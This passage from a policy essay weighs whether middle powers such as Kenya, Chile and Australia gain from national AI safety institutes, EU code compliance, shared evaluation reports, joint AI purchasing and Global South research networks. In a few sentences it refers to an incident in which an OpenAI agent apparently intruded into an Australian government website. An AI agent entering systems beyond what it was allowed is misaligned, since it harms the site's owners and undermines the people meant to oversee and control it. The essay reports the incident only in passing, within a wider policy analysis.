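Each of them seems right about different measures. Suppose a developer complies by removing detailed virology papers from its training data. It would have to pay for a second training run to sell a version trained on those papers elsewhere, so everyone would probably get the safer model. If the developer instead adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, it can switch the filter off outside Europe at almost no cost, though fear of lawsuits or bad publicity might stop it. If the measure is a test, the developer has to run it only once and the result is as useful in Nairobi as in Brussels, but the developer can send the report only to Brussels.

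Other countries could gain a lot from those reports if they could get and understand them. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026), written about six weeks before the more pessimistic essay, proposed that every report include a standard summary. It would state which version of the model evaluators tested, what access they had, how they got the best performance out of it, which statistics they used and which dangers they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether to accept the result or run another test. Without a common format, a developer might prepare a different package for each government.

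Christoph warned that the rules could become "an expensive island" and wanted the AI Office to publish a template before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. In September, Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) found that many of the issues most important to developers were still unclear.

Iradukunda suggests a more direct way for outsiders to benefit. A country could keep a database of serious incidents, sorted by the code's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office, which can question developers and restrict their models. A government without enforcement powers could then prompt the AI Office to act. But the office is short of staff and answers to Europeans, and Iradukunda warns that in such partnerships the side with more resources sets the agenda.

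Leicht is less dismissive of the code than his overall argument might suggest. He calls its safety chapter a very effective way to apply the law and objects mainly that politicians will not enforce it once it becomes burdensome. Soder and Prović (2025) similarly wrote in *From Code to Compliance* that the code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. Leicht also doubts that the code reveals much more than California's SB 53 already does. That is a fair challenge for a middle power, whose officials can read what developers publish under the California law for free. EU law mainly adds a regulator that can demand access to the model.

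EU law has lost much of its influence on other legislatures, as Leicht says. Its influence on AI models is still uncertain because enforcement has only just begun.

### Whether governments have already taken Leicht's advice

Schwab and colleagues use their mapping of laws and guidance to respond to Leicht. They write that these countries "have already made the pivot" he recommends, because most of the provisions they mapped concern how people use AI, for example in public purchasing, on online platforms and in banks. They treat this focus on use as a deliberate choice rather than a failed attempt to regulate developers.

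The study provides good evidence of what governments have written, but it addresses only part of Leicht's argument. He wants governments to build defences, secure supplies of AI and protect their economies, and the study left out most such policies because it covered only risk reduction. A ministry could publish ten guidelines on chatbot use and still be unprepared for AI-assisted attacks on its hospitals.

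The finding also fits his complaint about advocates. If governments preferred to regulate use all along, advocates were urging them to regulate development when they did not want to. But Australia's government changed its mind within weeks of learning that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its websites. Governments' preferences can shift quickly after an incident, and advocates who had stopped pushing for rules on development would have had no proposal ready.

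### What an institute offers even without influence

An institute can be worth having even if no developer changes a model because of it. Leicht's own programme would be hard to carry out without people who understand what current models can do. For example, a government has to decide how quickly hospitals must fix software vulnerabilities, and the answer depends on how much AI can help attackers.

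The same is true of buying AI. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends that middle powers combine some weaker domestic models with several deals to import the best foreign ones. Someone then has to judge which tasks the domestic model can handle. The company that built it and its American competitor both have an interest in the answer. An institute could test both models on the government's own tasks.

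For many other decisions, officials could read what the British institute publishes. Independent knowledge is worth paying for mainly when the available source has a reason to slant or withhold its findings, or when no one abroad has studied the local problem. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers' poor awareness of AI makes them much more likely to miss its benefits. That supports having experts in government, but not all of them need to be testers.

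Testing in local languages is the most distinctive benefit of a national institute, since foreign institutes and developers have little reason to do it well. It is also the easiest benefit to get without an institute, because a university can employ native speakers and run open-weight models. Someone in government still has to ask for the work and act on the results, though.

A seat where governments agree on methods is of limited value. Kenya has one in the Network, though not everyone recognises it as having an institute, and the countries that run the models have done most to shape the joint tests. An institute gives a country the ability to use its seat well. If the members negotiated a standard format for reports, as Christoph proposes, a delegate with testing experience could tell whether the format left out something important, such as how much time the testers had.

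A stronger argument for a national institute is that it helps a country prepare for a crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) that binding international rules have stalled and that a major AI crisis could remove the political obstacles to them. After a crisis, governments tend to expand arrangements they already have instead of inventing new ones. Chatham House therefore advises governments to draft agreements in advance and build networks that connect technical experts with each other and with policymakers. An institute whose staff already know their counterparts in London and Tokyo gives a country such a network.

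AI incidents may become more common. Schwab and colleagues cite a public database that recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though better reporting may explain part of the rise. They also cite Malonza (2026), who argues that the countries least equipped to detect AI failures would also find them hardest to absorb. But an institute alone is not enough. Australia announced its institute seven months before the OpenAI intrusion, and officials still lacked a procedure for handling it.

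British supporters also make an economic case. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI assurance, the work companies and research groups do to check AI systems, provides 12,500 jobs in Britain and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. According to a government plan, the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The present figure is encouraging, but a forecast many times larger is a poor basis for a budget. Other countries also lack Britain's early start and nearby frontier AI laboratory.

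### Cost, staff and testers for hire

Cost is not the main objection to a safety institute in a rich country. The Canadian government has promised its institute about C$100 million since 2024, if the planned expansion is all new money. The EU's latest tender for large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion in public funds. The money saved by closing every institute would hardly pay for one of those data centres. A budget like Canada's would be a serious sacrifice for Kenya, whose government would have to weigh it against spending on clinics and schools.

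Christoph notes that few evaluators are qualified to test frontier models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the British institute's most critical asset. That institute has hired leading specialists for less than companies would pay them. If a dozen governments recruit from the same small group, some will fail, and others will succeed only by weakening an ally's institute or a developer's safety team. A new institute contributes most when it trains people who would not otherwise have entered the field.

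Leicht makes a related complaint about safety advocates, who are also scarce. He says many bright people who want to help their home countries end up working on US policy instead. An institute could give some of them a job at home, but it could also take people he would rather see working on economic strategy.

Whether national institutions duplicate each other's work depends on what they test. If ten countries each measured how much the same model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the work would be wasted, and each extra test would give more people access to dangerous material. A second team using a different method can still catch errors, as Christoph acknowledges. Beyond that check, a country would learn more by testing the systems its own hospitals and banks use.

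A small country could hire private testers whenever it had a decision to make, instead of paying permanent staff. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have more experience than most new institutes, and the EU's AI Office already buys outside help.

A private tester needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, just as a government institute does. It may also want work from the developer, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Christoph points to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for testers' independence, access and openness. A government could write those conditions into its contracts, but it would still need staff who could choose the right test and recognise a bad one. Officials may also be unable to share intelligence with a contractor, especially a foreign one.

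Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose combining public and private testing. They want the British institute to set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body to certify domestic companies that meet them. A smaller country could do much the same with a handful of specialists who commission tests, check the results and brief ministers. That seems a better start for Chile or Kenya than a copy of the British institute. It would not suit a country that expects access to unreleased models, because developers are unlikely to give them to an office that has to send them to someone else for testing.

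### Proposals for acting together

A single middle power's institute has little to bargain with, so several writers want middle powers to combine their strengths. These writers disagree about which strengths to combine and how close to stay to the United States.

Brookings proposes a coalition to buy AI together, starting with Europe, Japan and South Korea. It would focus on AI for machines and infrastructure, such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Each government would commit a share of its purchasing in certain categories and let the other members' companies compete for it. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money on offer for the data centres. The coalition could begin with Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations that is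 developing models for robots.

This plan lists testing as just one of the things members could share. But a government that buys based on security and reliability needs someone to check both, and the institutes are obvious candidates. Joint purchasing would also make the institutes' findings matter more to companies, since a company that failed a test would lose customers in several countries at once.

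Brookings acknowledges several obstacles. The effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the United States could still restrict its computing power. Washington might also retaliate. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling partner governments that they could not join Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative, while belonging to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording could cover a coalition of allies. Nobody outside the department knows whether officials sent the letter.

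Leicht prefers closer integration with the United States. He told Tom Reed that the best outcome is an alliance-wide supply chain in which each country does what it is good at. He fears that middle powers will instead build their own models or shut out American ones. Schwab and colleagues report that he accepts purchasing rules that require the same evidence from every supplier, but sees a preference for domestic suppliers as the first step towards protectionism. The Brookings plan falls between these two kinds of rule. Buyers would judge suppliers on security and performance, but security would include a supplier's legal jurisdiction, so an American company could lose a contract however good its product was. Schwab and colleagues found no rule in their sample that favours domestic suppliers.

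In its advice on sovereign AI, Chatham House also considers alignment with the United States or China the most coherent path for many middle powers. A country could instead invest in one or two specialities and trade them for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. A good institute might be one of these, as Britain's probably was when it regained access in October.

The research group Forethought thinks middle powers should ask for far more. If the United States seemed to be heading for total dominance, they should first demand a pause. If that failed, they should demand that any superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. It is unclear why the United States would agree. Even if it did, the promise would be worth little unless other countries could check how the model behaved, which would require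 much deeper access than any of them has now.

Leicht describes an even more drastic plan from two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, in which middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He respects the organisations' honesty about how much force such a policy would need, but thinks no government would accept it, because each member would gain so much by defecting.

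According to Wilkinson and colleagues, agreements that include the great powers have been so hard to reach because the United States has little incentive to restrain its own industry, international institutions are weak, and private companies hold most of the information about what models can do. A coalition of middle powers could avoid the first problem by leaving the United States out, but it would still lack the companies' information. Chatham House expects durable rules only when doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating.

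The Australian incident was a small test of this theory. The government announced a binding law within about seven weeks of making the incident public. But the law would be national, and the Paris declaration, released a day before the announcement, is still voluntary. A minor crisis can evidently change one country's policy without producing an international agreement, though a disaster affecting several countries might do more.

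Countries may be able to cooperate before a crisis forces them to. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that many forums are already aligning on how to apply AI to shared problems without demanding uniform rules. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes (2026), who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become shared assessments and then requirements set by buyers. This approach is less dramatic than a treaty or a coalition with its own data centres, but closest to what the institutes already do.

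The money and purchasing commitments in the Brookings plan matter because declarations alone have a poor record. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had capital, binding orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European data project that produced years of standards work but no competitor to the American cloud companies. The Network is closer to Gaia-X because it publishes agreed methods but does not require any member to deliver a particular test by a particular date.

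### Who sets the priorities

Most of these plans begin with rich countries. Okolo and Raji (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, document how international AI governance has sidelined the priorities of the "Global Majority", roughly the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Okolo and Raji consider national and regional strategies the most practical response.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI shows how this happens. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven countries from outside the Council helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the others were high-income OECD members. No country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

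Leicht also favours national strategies, but he does so because he thinks international governance cannot control the United States. Okolo and Raji's objection is that international governance does not represent most of the world. A Nigerian official could accept Leicht's advice to put the national interest first and still want a say in international rules, because those rules will affect Nigeria whether or not they restrain the United States.

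An institute could let these countries set their own research agenda, provided that foreign funders and partners do not set it for them. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* reports the launch of a Global South network for AI safety research. The speakers included senior figures from India's AI programme and the Kenyan government, and representatives of Microsoft and the Gates Foundation. Outside support may be the only way to pay for the work at first. The network's choice of tests will show how independent its members are, for example whether it tests for fraud in Kiswahili or for the risks that worry people in San Francisco.

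### Disagreements about facts and disagreements about aims

Evidence could settle several of these disputes. Testers in Paris and São Paulo could check whether companies follow the EU's code outside the EU by putting the same dangerous requests to the same product on the same day. Different answers would support Christoph's view, while matching answers would be consistent with Iradukunda's, though the company might have had other reasons to keep a single version. Even a small institute could run this comparison, since it needs only ordinary paid access.

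Leicht's claim that advocates damage their own reputation is also empirical, but he bases it on his impressions of the debate rather than a survey of officials. No one has shown how often an institute's findings change what its government does, either. Researchers could look for cases in which a ministry rejected a product, fixed its systems or changed a rule because of a test. If they found few after several years, the case for independent knowledge would look much weaker.

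Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Some advocates would use a country's influence to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, while Leicht wants governments to look after their own citizens first. He acknowledges that some advocates consider preventing extinction the most important national interest, but says they have not persuaded many governments. Brookings and Leicht might agree on what independence from American suppliers would cost and still disagree on whether to pay for it. Nor could a Kenyan minister settle by experiment whether AI-assisted fraud in Kiswahili should take priority over AI assistance with biological weapons.

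These aims conflict less when a country sets up an institute than when it regulates AI. A country whose rules provoke Washington may lose trade or access to models, while most of the safety benefits go to others. A team that tests models for the government's own use serves the country's citizens directly, and what it publishes can help people elsewhere at little extra cost.
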